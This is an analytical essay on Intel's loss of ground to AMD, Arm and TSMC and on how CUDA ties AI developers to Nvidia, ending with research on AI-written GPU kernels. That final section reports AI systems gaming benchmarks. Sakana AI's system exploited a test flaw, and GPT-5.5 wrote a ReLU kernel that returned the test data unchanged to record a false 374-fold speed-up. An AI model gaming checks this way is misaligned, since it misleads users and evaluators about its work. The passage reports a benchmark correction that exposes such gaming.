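Around 2000, server programs were outgrowing 32-bit processors, which let a program address only 4 gigabytes of memory. For large servers, Intel and Hewlett-Packard developed Itanium, a 64-bit processor that first shipped in 2001. AMD had no licence to copy its new instruction set, so if Itanium had succeeded, Intel would have had no compatible rival. But Itanium ran existing x86 programs slowly. New programs ran fast only if compilers, which turn source code into instructions, found enough operations for the chip to carry out at once, and they often could not.

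AMD extended x86 to 64 bits instead of replacing it. Its Opteron server chip, released in April 2003, ran 64-bit programs and also ran 32-bit ones at full speed, so companies could keep their existing software and change it later. Microsoft wrote a version of Windows for AMD's new instructions and did not want to support a second, incompatible set from Intel. Intel announced in February 2004 that it would adopt AMD's extension, and it stopped shipping Itanium in 2021. Intel could not abandon x86 because of the same applications barrier that had protected it from rivals.

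AMD's share of x86 server processors reached about a quarter in 2006. Intel released a much better design that year, AMD's next chips arrived late or performed poorly, and by 2017 AMD's share had fallen below 1%. That year AMD released a new line of server processors called EPYC. It built these from several small chips in one package, which wastes less silicon than one large chip because a manufacturing defect ruins a smaller piece. From 2019, TSMC made the most important of these small chips on a more advanced process than Intel had for its own server chips.

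AMD's server share rose to about 11% at the end of 2021 and 23% at the end of 2023. It was 35.5% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Lilly. That figure may be too low. Martin (2026) explained in *Intel’s CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low* that Intel's server count includes chips for storage and networking equipment, while AMD's does not. When Mercury corrected for this, AMD's second-quarter share came out at 46.4% instead of 34.5%.

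On the uncorrected figures, AMD took nine years to win a third of the server market, gaining a little under four percentage points a year. Its growth was this slow even though its chips ran the same programs as Intel's and were often faster or cheaper. Server buyers test a new processor for months before relying on it, and they replace machines only every few years.

AMD has also gained in PCs, though less steadily. Martin reported that its share of laptop processors reached 28.9% in the second quarter of 2026, up 8.4 points in a year. Its desktop share fell from 35% to 29.9% in the following quarter. Mercury's likely explanation, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Intel 5,1 százalékpontot nyert az asztali processzorok piacán* (2026), is that Intel moved supply to desktops when demand for laptop chips fell.

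### Phones

Apple looked for a processor for the first iPhone shortly after agreeing to put Intel chips in its Macs. Paul Otellini, Intel's chief executive from 2005 to 2013, later said that Apple would not pay more than a certain price, which was below what Intel expected the chip to cost. Stratechery's *Paul Otellini’s Intel* quotes his admission that the cost forecast was wrong and "the volume was 100x what anyone thought". The iPhone went on sale in 2007 with an Arm processor made by Samsung.

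A PC chip maker had good reasons to find phones unattractive. In a hypothetical example, a PC processor that sells for $100 and costs $40 to make earns $60, while a phone chip that sells for $15 and costs $12 earns $3. Under these assumptions, Intel would have had to sell twenty phone chips to match the profit on one PC processor, and before 2007 few people expected phone chips to sell in such volumes. But manufacturers shipped about a billion smartphones in 2013, roughly three times the number of PCs.

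The stock of PC software didn't help Intel in phones, because users didn't expect to run Windows programs on them and developers wrote new apps for the iPhone and Android. Phone makers cared most about battery life, which Arm's designers had worked on for years. Arm also licensed its technology widely, so phone makers could choose among several competing chip suppliers.

Intel eventually put x86 chips into Android phones in 2012, but by then an applications barrier worked against it. Many Android apps contained Arm instructions, so Intel had to supply software to translate them, as DEC had done for Alpha users who wanted Windows programs. Intel also subsidised manufacturers that used its chips in tablets. Its mobile division lost $4.2 billion in 2014, and Intel gave up on phone processors in 2016. When Arm listed its shares in 2023, it said its technology was in more than 99% of smartphones.

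Stratechery argues that cost was only part of the reason Intel missed the iPhone. It assumes the chip under discussion was XScale, an Arm-based processor that Intel sold off in 2006. Intel saw itself as the company that designed x86, and building a business on another company's instruction set did not fit that view. However, a contract for the first iPhone would probably not have given Intel lasting control. Apple began using phone processors it designed itself in 2010, and Intel could have done little to stop it. Intel could have kept the manufacturing work, though, which later became very important.

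### Amazon and Apple design their own processors

Amazon bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip designer, in January 2015, and began renting out servers with its own Arm processor, Graviton, in November 2018. The same group later designed Amazon's AI chips. Unlike a new processor supplier in the 1990s, Amazon had a guaranteed first customer, because it could move its own services to Graviton. It also did not need to persuade anybody to buy a computer, since customers could rent a Graviton server for an hour and compare the bill.

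Cloud software was also easier to move to a new type of processor than PC software. Much of it ran on Linux, an operating system whose source code anyone can recompile. Many companies had written their own programs and still had the source code, and programs in languages such as Python often needed no changes. Amazon advertised up to 40% better performance for the price on the second Graviton generation, which was enough to justify some testing and recompiling. In December 2024, Amazon said Graviton made up more than half of the processor capacity it had added over the previous two years. Microsoft and Google introduced their own Arm server processors in 2023 and 2024.

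Arm servers now account for over 45% of server revenue. Shilov (2026), in *Arm servers capture over 45% of data center market revenue*, attributes this mainly to GPU clusters. Nvidia's most popular racks contain Arm processors that Nvidia designed, so the price of the entire rack, including the GPUs, counts as Arm revenue. Arm's share of server processors is much lower. Still, Nvidia has kept Intel out of many of the world's most expensive computers by supplying its own CPUs.

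In June 2020 Apple announced that it would move the Mac to its own Arm processors over about two years, and the first, the M1, went on sale that November. Mac users owned programs compiled for x86, and most could not recompile them. The same problem had defeated Intel's rivals in the 1990s. Every Arm Mac came with access to Rosetta 2, which translated existing x86 programs to run on the new processors.

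When a user installed or first opened an Intel program, Rosetta converted its x86 instructions into Arm instructions and saved the result for later launches. Some programs, including web browsers, produce new instructions while they run, and Rosetta translated those as they appeared.

The hardest part of the translation was handling memory. Modern processors have several cores that work at the same time and share data. On an x86 chip, if one core writes two values to memory, the others see them appear in that order. Arm chips may let them appear in a different order, which saves time but can break a program written for x86. A translator can prevent this by adding instructions around memory operations, but these slow the program down. Apple gave the M1 a mode that followed the x86 rule, so Rosetta could leave most of those instructions out.

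In early tests, translated programs ran at roughly 80% of the speed of native ones. If a new chip is 1.5 times as fast as the old one, a program translated at that rate runs 1.2 times as fast as before. Many Mac users therefore got a faster computer without replacing any software. Alpha's users had rarely gotten this benefit, because translation used up most of the chip's speed advantage.

Translation gave developers time to produce Arm versions of their software, and Apple used its control of the Mac to get them to do so. Its developer tools could compile the same source code into a single file with both Intel and Arm versions. Developers also knew that Apple would soon stop selling Intel Macs, so they had no reason to wait to see whether the new processor would succeed. Microsoft released a native version of Office in December 2020, and Adobe released a native version of Photoshop in March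 2021. Apple replaced its last Intel model in June 2023. In 2025 it announced that general support for Rosetta would end after macOS 27, the version due in autumn 2026.

Macs were only about 8% of the PCs sold in 2020, so their loss did limited damage to Intel's revenue. But Apple had shown that a company that controls both an operating system and all the computers that run it could remove the x86 applications barrier in a few years. Windows PCs have moved more slowly, partly because their makers sell both x86 and Arm models and developers can keep writing software for the larger number of x86 PCs. Qualcomm supplies Arm chips for some Windows laptops, and Martin notes that Nvidia is entering the same market with its RTX Spark processor.

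### How phones and GPUs paid for TSMC's lead

Until about 2015, Intel usually had the best chip factories in the world. Each new manufacturing process fits more transistors into the same area, which makes chips faster, cheaper or less power-hungry. The industry names processes in nanometres, although the numbers no longer correspond to any single measurement. Intel's 14-nanometre process arrived in 2014, about a year late. Intel planned to follow it with a 10-nanometre process in about 2016, but did not ship 10-nanometre chips in large numbers until 2019, or in its main server line until 2021.

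With its 10-nanometre process, Intel had tried to increase transistor density by about 2.7 times in one step, using lithography equipment that had to print the finest patterns in several passes. Each extra pass created more opportunities for defects, and too few of the finished chips worked. In 2018 TSMC began volume production of its 7-nanometre process, which was roughly comparable to Intel's 10-nanometre process. In July 2020 Intel said that its own 7-nanometre process was also about a year behind schedule. By then TSMC was making 5-nanometre chips for Apple.

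Volume had helped Intel beat the RISC companies in the 1990s, and now it helped TSMC. Engineers improve a manufacturing process by finding out why chips fail, and they learn faster when they make more chips. A billion phones need less than three times as much silicon as 300 million PCs, because phone processors are smaller. But Apple wanted the newest process every year or two and ordered enough chips for TSMC to build new factories with confidence. TSMC's capital spending rose from about $6 billion in 2010 to $30 billion in 2021.

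Phones brought in about half of TSMC's revenue in 2020. High-performance computing, a category that includes Nvidia's GPUs, overtook phones in 2022 and then grew much faster because of AI. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia resets the economics of AI factories, again* (2026) estimates that the volume of these orders lowered TSMC's manufacturing costs to about 30% below Intel's. This is an analyst's estimate, not a published cost, but Intel's own purchases also suggest that TSMC had lower costs. By 2024, Intel was paying TSMC to make the main computing parts of some of its laptop and desktop processors.

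TSMC also strengthened Intel's other rivals. AMD had given up its factories in 2009 and Amazon never had any, but both could have TSMC make their chips using a process that phone buyers had largely paid for. When Intel declined to make the iPhone chip, it lost some of the volume that might have kept its factories ahead, and that volume helped TSMC make better chips for Intel's competitors in PCs and servers.

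### Why Intel's profits fell so late

Intel's best years came long after the iPhone.

| Year | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $38.3 billion | 52% | $8.2 billion |
| 2011 | $54.0 billion | 63% | $17.5 billion |
| 2015 | $55.4 billion | 63% | $14.0 billion |
| 2018 | $70.8 billion | 62% | $23.3 billion |
| 2020 | $77.9 billion | 56% | $23.7 billion |
| 2022 | $63.1 billion | 43% | $2.3 billion |
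| 2024 | $53.1 billion | 33% | −$11.7 billion |
| 2025 | $52.85 billion | 35% | −$2.21 billion |

Intel's revenue barely grew between 2011 and 2015, while smartphone sales roughly tripled. Its gross margin stayed at roughly 60% or higher, so an investor who looked only at profitability would have seen little wrong. Operating profit peaked in 2020, 13 years after the iPhone's launch and four years after Intel left the phone market.

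Part of the reason is that phones increased demand for Intel's server chips. Messages, maps and videos on phones relied on computers in data centres, and until about 2019 Intel made nearly all of the processors in those computers. Its sales to data centres grew from about $10 billion in 2011 to $26 billion in 2020 and earned higher margins than PC chips. The manufacturing delays also did little immediate harm, because Intel kept making chips in factories it had already paid for and AMD could not yet supply enough to replace them.

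Profits then fell quickly because Intel's costs were largely fixed. Suppose a chip maker has $60 billion of revenue, $35 billion of fixed costs and other costs equal to 20% of sales. It earns $13 billion. If its revenue falls by a quarter, to $45 billion, it earns only $1 billion. Competition was only part of the cause of Intel's decline. PC demand dropped sharply in 2022 after the pandemic, the loss in 2024 included large write-downs, and Intel was spending heavily on new factories to catch up with TSMC. Even so, Intel made an operating loss on flat revenue in 2025 while still selling about 70% of all x86 processors.

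### Intel in late 2026

Intel is recovering, mostly because AI data centres need ordinary processors as well as accelerators. Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.51 billion and a gross margin of 43%. Data centre revenue rose 78% in a year to $7.3 billion, while revenue from the group that includes PC chips fell 5% to $8.1 billion. Intel expects its gross margin to fall to 37.1% in the fourth quarter.

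Most of the growth in Intel's data centre revenue appears to come from higher prices or more expensive models. Mercury found that shipments of x86 server processors were nearly 20% higher in the second quarter than a year earlier, while Intel's share fell from about 73% to 65.5%. Intel's own shipments therefore grew only about 8%, yet Intel (2026) reported that its data centre revenue grew 59%. The comparison is imperfect because Intel's data centre group also sells other products, but it suggests that a supplier can lose share and still raise its prices when buyers cannot get enough chips.

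Intel made an operating profit of $1.8 billion in the second quarter but a net loss of $11.0 billion. Much of the difference came from Intel shares held in escrow for the US government, which produced an accounting loss of $13.6 billion over the first half of the year. This loss grows when Intel's share price rises, so it is poor evidence that the business is failing.

Intel's shares still fell by as much as 30.3% on 30 October in response to its third-quarter results, according to Europa Press' *Intel se desploma hasta un 30% tras perder 11.441 millones de dólares* (2026). The company had forecast weaker sales than analysts expected, and its finance chief thought the PC slowdown would last through at least the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *CNBC Reports 20% Intel Share Drop After Results; Company Flags PC Slowdown* (2026).

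AMD, which once survived as a second source for Intel's designs, is now close to Intel's size. Its data centre revenue in the same quarter was $8.5 billion (TechSpot, *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth*, 2026), already higher than Intel's, though AMD's figure includes accelerators. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reported that AMD's server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses had both more than doubled.

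Intel also has new shareholders. The US government took a stake of about 10% in August 2025, and later that year Intel credited Nvidia and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, with strengthening its finances. Intel's factories have started making server chips on 18A, its newest process, but they still make chips mainly for Intel itself. Intel therefore still lacks the volume of outside orders that TSMC gained from phones and GPUs.

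### Microsoft lost phones too

Microsoft failed in phones at least as badly as Intel. It bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 for about $7 billion and wrote off $7.6 billion the next year. By 2016 Windows had less than 1% of the smartphone market. Yet between the years ending June 2007 and June 2025, Microsoft's revenue grew from $51 billion to $282 billion, and its operating profit grew from $18.5 billion to $128.5 billion.

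Microsoft had a second source of lock-in that did not depend on Windows. Businesses had years of documents in Office formats, employees who knew the programs, and customers who used them. Microsoft could offer Office on iPhones and iPads for the cost of writing new versions, and from 2011 it sold Office 365 as a subscription, so it no longer had to wait for someone to buy a new PC. It also built Azure, a cloud business that rents out computers and runs Linux as well as Windows. Azure's revenue passed $75 billion in the year to June 2025.

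Unlike Microsoft's software, Intel's processors could not follow customers to other devices. An iPhone owner could use Word but had no use for an x86 chip. Intel's factories also needed a large, steady flow of orders, whereas another copy of Office cost Microsoft almost nothing. Intel might have followed its customers by manufacturing Arm chips for Apple and others, but it would have had to run its factories as a business separate from x86, which it did not seriously attempt until much later.

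Microsoft, Intel's partner in the PC, benefited from some of Intel's losses. Its support for AMD's 64-bit instructions helped keep a second supplier in the market. As a cloud company, it became one of the large buyers trying to pay less for processors, and it could buy from AMD or design its own Arm processor.

### Management error or weaker lock-in?

A simpler explanation is that Intel's managers made bad decisions. They declined to make the iPhone's chip, sold XScale, chose an overambitious 10-nanometre process and were slow to adopt extreme ultraviolet lithography, a newer technique that prints fine patterns in fewer passes. Intel had invested in the maker of the lithography machines in 2012, but TSMC was the first to use them in volume production. Otellini regretted the iPhone decision. *Paul Otellini*, a post by kenekaplan on the technology forum Slashdot, quotes him as saying "My gut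 told me to say yes."

*Deep Moats and Platform Shifts in Computing* also gives some weight to leadership, noting that Intel's decline became apparent only after its founding generation had stepped down and predicting that Nvidia would remain strong as long as Jensen Huang was in charge. But it mainly argues that changes of platform, such as the move to phones, defeat dominant companies, and that direct competitors rarely do. The move to phones fits that argument, but AMD competed with Intel directly and took more than a third of its server market. Phones harmed Intel's older businesses mainly through TSMC, whose factories helped AMD compete.

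Bad management is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Intel also made serious mistakes in the early 2000s and they did less lasting damage. It backed Itanium, and its Pentium 4 used too much power for the speed it delivered. AMD won about a quarter of the server market, but Intel recovered nearly all of it within a few years of releasing a better chip. After the 10-nanometre delay, Intel again improved its products, but AMD has kept gaining, and neither Apple nor Amazon has returned to using only Intel chips.

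The comparison is imperfect because the later mistake was worse. In 2006 Intel had a poor design but excellent factories, so a new design could fix the problem. By 2020 its factories were behind too, and factories take much longer to fix than designs. If Intel had delivered 10 nanometres on time, it would almost certainly have lost less to AMD and might have kept Apple longer.

But some customers had started to leave before Intel's manufacturing fell behind. Apple was designing its own phone processors by 2010, and Amazon bought Annapurna six months before Intel first announced that its 10-nanometre process would be late. Both companies could afford a design team, needed enough chips to justify the expense and controlled the software they would have to move to the new chips. Better management could have made Intel's chips more attractive to them, but it could not have made them as dependent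 on Intel as PC makers were in the 1990s.

Bad management explains much of the timing and size of Intel's losses, but weaker lock-in better explains why it struggled to win customers back. Intel had survived large mistakes when its customers had no practical alternative. By the late 2010s, they could buy from AMD, rent Arm servers, or design their own processors for TSMC to make.

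## CUDA: what ties AI developers to Nvidia, and what loosens the tie

Intel's largest customers began to leave once they could move their software to other processors without too much difficulty. For Nvidia's customers, much of the difficulty of moving comes from CUDA, which Nvidia has been building since 2006.

Before CUDA, a scientist who wanted to calculate on a graphics chip had to set up the work as a drawing task, for example by storing a table of numbers as an image. In 2006 Nvidia released a GPU with many simple cores that could do general arithmetic, along with free tools for programming it in an extended version of C. A 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, compared what followed to Intel and Microsoft's PCs, where users and programs had attracted each other.

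Most of the early chips were gaming cards. Lattner (2025), in *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 3*, gives much of the credit to Nvidia's decision to keep its whole range compatible, so that a student could learn CUDA on a cheap PC and later run the same program on an expensive server. (Chris Lattner, a compiler engineer, co-founded Modular, which sells an alternative to CUDA.)

Neural networks became an important use of CUDA in 2012, when researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet on two gaming cards and it won an image-recognition contest. Nvidia released cuDNN, a library of common neural-network operations, in 2014. Google published TensorFlow in 2015, and Meta published PyTorch in 2016. These frameworks let a researcher describe a model in a few lines of Python and leave the details to the software underneath. Nvidia's engineers tuned that software for Nvidia chips, which saved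 Google and Meta the work and, in Lattner's view, tied both frameworks to Nvidia's hardware.

CUDA is free to use, but only Nvidia can change its core. Legenvre and Autio, two business school professors, argue that this combination created much of the lock-in. The free tools attracted developers, and those who had spent years mastering them were reluctant to start again on another platform. Legenvre and Autio count more than 4 million CUDA developers.

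### The layers between a model and a chip

A researcher might write one line of PyTorch that multiplies a table of inputs by a table of weights, and another that replaces negative results with zero. Apart from a setting that selects the device, the code does not specify a chip, and PyTorch can run it on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and others. In the terms of the Microsoft case, PyTorch is middleware, like the browser that worried Bill Gates, and Nvidia does not control it.

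Developers still can't switch chips freely, because their programs may run more slowly on the new ones. If a buyer's programs ran at 80% of full speed, about as fast as Apple's Rosetta ran translated Mac programs, it would need $1.25 billion of accelerators instead of $1 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Is Nvidia becoming the de facto AI mainframe?* (2024) argued that AI models need so much computing power that their developers will not accept such a slowdown.

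Below PyTorch, a compiler translates the researcher's code into instructions for the chip and looks for steps it can merge. Suppose a model adds a constant to each of 100 million two-byte numbers and then sets the negative results to zero. Done separately, each step reads 200 megabytes from memory and writes them back, so the two steps move 800 megabytes in all. A merged step reads and writes the data only once, moving 400 megabytes. The part of the compiler that finds such merges works for any chip, but the part that produces the instructions is specific to the chip, and the chip's maker usually pays to write it.

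PyTorch calls libraries for its heaviest computations, such as Nvidia's cuBLAS for matrix multiplication and cuDNN for other common operations. A rival has to supply libraries with the same functions and similar speed. CUDA had about 250 libraries in 2023, but a language model uses only a few, so a rival can concentrate on those. The rival pays for most of this work, although its first customers also spend time finding bugs.

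NCCL, another Nvidia library, handles communication between chips. When thousands of chips train one model, each chip calculates adjustments from its own share of the data, and NCCL adds these up and returns the total to every chip. AMD maintains its own version. Nvidia refused in 2025 to help AMD adapt that version to a coming redesign, according to *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026). But in June 2026 Nvidia accepted AMD's code into NIXL, a library that moves data between machines during inference, so AMD no longer needs to maintain a separate copy of NIXL.

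Hand-written kernels are much harder to move. AI companies and researchers write them when the libraries are too slow or lack an operation. A well-known example is FlashAttention, which speeds up attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to the others, by working in blocks small enough to stay in the chip's fastest memory. FlashAttention-2 ran on the H100 but reached only about 35% of the chip's peak speed. FlashAttention-3, written specifically for the H100's Hopper generation, reached about 75%. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, wrote some of its code in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia chips.

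Code this specialised doesn't carry over well to Nvidia's own next chip. An old Windows program usually ran faster on a new Intel processor without any changes, but an old CUDA kernel may leave much of a new GPU idle, even though it will usually run. Lattner expected the industry to rewrite everything for Blackwell. Customers who stay with Nvidia therefore also pay for rewriting, and a company that is about to rewrite a kernel anyway gives up less by writing it for another chip. The amount of rewriting varies between chip generations. Shan and colleagues found that Nvidia's Rubin chips use instructions very similar to Blackwell's, whereas AMD's MI455X has a completely different instruction set from its predecessor, the MI355X, so in 2026 AMD's existing customers may have more to rewrite than Nvidia's.

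The chip's maker supplies the driver, the program the operating system uses to control the chip. The driver loads compiled kernels, assigns memory and reports faults. Neither the driver nor the compiled kernels can run on another company's chip.

Software also depends on how the chips are connected. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split it across several and put the parts that exchange the most data on the chips with the fastest connections. In an NVL72 rack, 72 GPUs share such connections. A split designed for 72 chips will run badly on a machine that connects only eight at full speed, so an AI company that moves to such a machine has to pay to design and test a new one.

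### What the licence forbids

Under NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), the licence for CUDA 13.3, developers may use the tools to write applications "only for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs". They may not decompile anything the tools produce in order to translate it for another company's chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* traced this ban to the licence installed with CUDA 11.6, because the licences for versions 11.4 and 11.5 did not include it. The article suggested that the likely targets were a group of Chinese GPU makers and ZLUDA, a program that runs compiled CUDA software on other GPUs and to which Intel and AMD had both contributed.

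These terms would hinder a tool like Rosetta for AI chips, because Rosetta worked by translating compiled programs. They matter less to a company that has its own source code. Developers keep ownership of their applications under the licence, and on a plain reading it does not stop them from rewriting their own code for another chip. AMD's main translation tools work on source code. But the rewritten program cannot include Nvidia's libraries, so the licence makes moving hardest when a program depends heavily on them. It is unclear how a court would treat the ban on translation.

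### Why training binds harder than inference

In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step. Each calculates its adjustments to the model, waits for the others, receives the total and starts again. If one chip needs 1.2 seconds for a step that the others finish in one second, the step takes 1.2 seconds for all of them. Failures are also common at this scale. If a chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 will have a failure about every four and a half hours. The software has to save its progress regularly so that it can replace the failed chip and continue.

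Debugging is harder still. A small arithmetic error may make the model learn slightly worse without crashing the program, so engineers notice it only days later. They then have to work out whether the cause is a bad idea, a programming mistake, or a fault in a library or chip. On Nvidia's hardware they can usually suspect the library last, because so many other companies use it every day. On a less familiar chip they have more possible causes to check while an expensive cluster sits idle.

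Researchers also keep changing the design of their models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, released in April 2026, mixes three kinds of attention across its 43 layers and sends each token through some of its 256 specialised sub-networks, called experts. While adapting the model's training to its MI355X, AMD found that each of these choices broke an assumption in the standard version of Megatron-LM, a widely used training program that Nvidia developed. A laboratory that tries many designs will discard most of them, so it wants each to run quickly without weeks of kernel writing. Training also needs a second set of kernels, which work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust it.

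It is still possible to train models on other companies' chips. Google trains its leading models on TPUs, but it spent years building the chips, the compiler and the network together.

Inference is easier to move to other chips. A company that serves a few models for months can spread the cost of tuning over a very large number of requests. Because its customers don't see which chip handles their requests, it can also send 1% of them to a new chip, compare the answers and the cost, and switch back to Nvidia's chips if something goes wrong. Many companies also use open-source serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang, which already support several kinds of chip. Once someone gets a model working on AMD's chips in vLLM, everyone else can use the result.

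Andrew Dieckman, who runs AMD's data centre GPU business, says he hardly discusses CUDA with customers any more because they work in model-serving programs and never touch it. 快科技's *NVIDIA最深的护城河要凉！AMD放言：CUDA已不值一提* (2026), a Chinese news report on his remarks, points out that AMD has an obvious interest in saying so, and that a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a data centre may prefer a proven system to a cheaper one.

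But inference on the largest models is becoming more like training. A model first processes the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates its answer one token at a time, which depends more on memory. Operators can run these two stages on different machines and adjust the number of each, but they must then move the data computed from the prompt, called the KV cache, between machines. Shan and colleagues estimate that the cache is about 290 megabytes for an 8,192-token prompt to DeepSeek-R1.

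Operators also spread a model's experts over more chips. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in each layer that uses them, so using 64 GPUs instead of eight reduces the number each GPU must hold per layer from 32 to four. This leaves more memory for requests, and Nvidia has reported up to 2.28 times as much output per GPU from spreading out a later DeepSeek model's experts. Spreading them also brings back the need for many chips to exchange data quickly and without errors.

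Software for combining these techniques has been available for Nvidia's chips since early 2024, but AMD had no public equivalent until January 2026. Until engineers fixed a fault in March 2026, DeepSeek-R1 scored close to zero on a test of school mathematics when SemiAnalysis ran it on AMD chips with a particular combination of optimisations. It scored above 95% without one of them. A cloud company that served wrong answers for a day because of such a fault could easily lose more than it had saved on chips.

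Nvidia made a similar argument to Business Insider, saying that inference and AI agents need more tuning across the whole system, which makes its combination of hardware and software more valuable. In the same article, Marshall Choy, an executive at the Korean chip start-up Rebellions, disagreed. He said CUDA no longer decides who wins in inference, where buyers care more about serving models at a profit than about having the most powerful chip. 凤凰网科技's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026) summarised both positions. Choy's is reasonable for a company that runs a mid-sized model on a single machine, and Nvidia's for one that spreads a very large model over a whole rack.

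### When switching pays

A buyer gains by switching if the savings over the life of the new chips exceed the cost of moving its software, which engineers call porting. If *A* is yearly spending on accelerators, *s* the share of it that the rival saves, *T* the number of years and *C* the cost of porting, switching pays when

*A* × *s* × *T* > *C*, or *A* > *C* / (*s* × *T*).

Suppose switching to a rival saves a buyer 20% for three years and porting costs $50 million. To come out ahead, the buyer must spend more than 50 / (0.2 × 3), or about $83 million a year. At the rack prices that Epoch AI collected, that amount would buy 24 to 32 NVL72 racks.

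| Illustrative case | Yearly spending at which switching pays |
|---|---|
| 20% saving, three years, $50 million of porting | $83 million |
| Porting takes a year, leaving two years of savings | $125 million |
| Nvidia cuts its prices and the saving falls to 10% | $167 million |
| Porting costs $5 million | $8 million |

The saving from a rival's chip depends on its speed as well as its price. If the chip costs 36% less than Nvidia's but poor kernels hold it to 80% of the useful speed, the same work costs 0.64 / 0.8, or 80% as much, which is a saving of 20%. If the chip reaches only 64% of the speed of Nvidia's, the saving disappears.

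A hyperscaler that spends $10 billion a year would save $6 billion over three years in the first case, more than a hundred times the cost of porting. It would have to port again when models and chips change, but even porting ten times would cost less than a tenth of the savings. If porting were the only obstacle, the largest buyers would have left Nvidia already. They still buy its chips partly because rivals cannot supply enough and partly because a rival's chip may not deliver cheaper tokens once engineers have tuned both.

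Cloud companies have another reason to keep buying Nvidia's chips, since they rent much of their capacity to smaller customers, who would have to port their own programs to use other chips. Business Insider, as summarised by 凤凰网科技, reported that Amazon's internal documents describe CUDA as a main obstacle to the adoption of its Trainium and Inferentia chips. Amazon can easily pay to move its own software, but a start-up that rents $2 million of computing a year would save $1.2 million over three years in the first case, so it has no reason to spend even a tenth of the $50 million.

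### Portable kernel languages

Kernel writers can reduce the work of porting by using a language that runs on several kinds of chip. The best known is Triton, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. In CUDA, a programmer specifies what thousands of small threads do and manages the chip's fast memory by hand. In Triton, she describes an operation on a block of numbers, such as a 128-by-128 square, and the compiler divides the work among the threads. Triton looks like Python and is easier than CUDA for most AI researchers to learn.

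Communications of the ACM reported in 2023 that Triton still needed Nvidia's compiler and did not yet support other chips. Triton now also runs on AMD's GPUs. PyTorch's compiler generates Triton code for GPUs, so many researchers use the language without writing it. Newer languages include TileLang, which DeepSeek uses. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says TileLang and coding agents have made AI software easier to develop.

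Modular built its own language and serving software mainly so that code could run on different chips. *Achieving State-of-the-Art Performance on AMD MI355* (Sharpe, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes how Modular's engineers got the software running on AMD's MI355 within two weeks of first having access to the chip. They could do this because the company had already spent several years on the parts that do not depend on the chip. This moved the work of portability from every user to one supplier. Modular now belongs to Qualcomm, which also sells chips.

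A portable program may still be slow. The best size for a block of numbers depends on how much fast memory a chip has and how it multiplies matrices. AMD's MI455X has 320 kilobytes of this memory per computing unit, more than Nvidia's equivalent, so a block size that suits one chip may waste some of the other's capacity. Portable languages also support new hardware features later than CUDA does. Nvidia builds support for a feature into CUDA before the chip goes on sale, and the developers of a portable language then have to find a way to express it. For these reasons, Triton has done more to spread AMD-compatible code than to replace the fastest hand-written kernels.

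### Can AI write the kernels?

Porting costs consist mainly of engineers' time, so AI models that write good kernels could reduce these costs much more than a new language could. The early evidence was unreliable. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese company, said its system wrote CUDA kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's. Outside engineers soon found that one kernel, reported to be about 150 times faster, was actually three times slower, and Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the test.

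Most researchers measure progress in AI-written CUDA kernels with KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks from Stanford University. In each task, a model receives PyTorch code and must write a CUDA kernel that gives the same results faster. When the benchmark appeared in early 2025, the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than a fifth of the tasks. By 2026, leading models appeared to beat PyTorch's speed comfortably.

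*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they really were. The researchers, from Meta and Stanford, gave the tasks to seven models and ran the resulting kernels on Nvidia's H200. Each model had five independent attempts at every task but could not test and revise its work. The researchers counted the fastest correct attempt.

They found that the original benchmark made the models look better than they were, partly because it compared their kernels with PyTorch in a slow mode. Nvidia's recent chips can multiply matrices up to eight times as fast if they round the numbers slightly, and PyTorch users can turn this on with one line of code. A model could therefore gain a large speed-up just by using the faster mode in its kernel.

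The benchmark also tested kernels only with numbers between zero and one. One task was ReLU, the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, wrote a kernel that recognised the shape of the test data and returned it unchanged. The answer was correct because the data contained no negative numbers, and the benchmark recorded a 374-fold speed-up. Zhang and colleagues added tests with the inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and stopped counting kernels that failed any of them.

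With the original method, GPT-5.5's kernels ran on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. With the corrected method the figure was 0.88, so they took about 14% longer, and the other six models did worse. Nearly all of the change on tasks with several operations came from the fairer comparison with PyTorch, while the extra tests made a larger difference on single operations. These are GPT-5.5's corrected results:

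| Task | Number of tasks | Correct | Average speed compared with PyTorch | Faster than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operation | 100 | 99% | 0.90× | 52% |
| Several operations in a row | 97 | 99% | 0.85× | 65% |
| Complete model | 50 | 96% | 0.92× | 32% |

The averages understate how useful the kernels are, because engineers don't have to use the slow ones. Suppose a model writes one kernel that runs twice as fast as PyTorch's and another that runs at 0.4 times its speed. The geometric mean, which Zhang and colleagues use, is 0.89. An engineer who keeps the fast kernel and uses PyTorch for the other task gets an average of 1.41. But 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels had higher peak memory use than PyTorch's.

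The researchers ran these tests in May 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. The researchers also did not let the models run a kernel, measure it and try again, which is the method that works best in practice. *VortexSynth* (2026), a paper on benchmarks for GPU design, cites CUDA-L2, a system that used repeated trial and feedback to beat cuBLAS at multiplying matrices of many shapes. Nvidia's engineers have been tuning cuBLAS since CUDA's early years.

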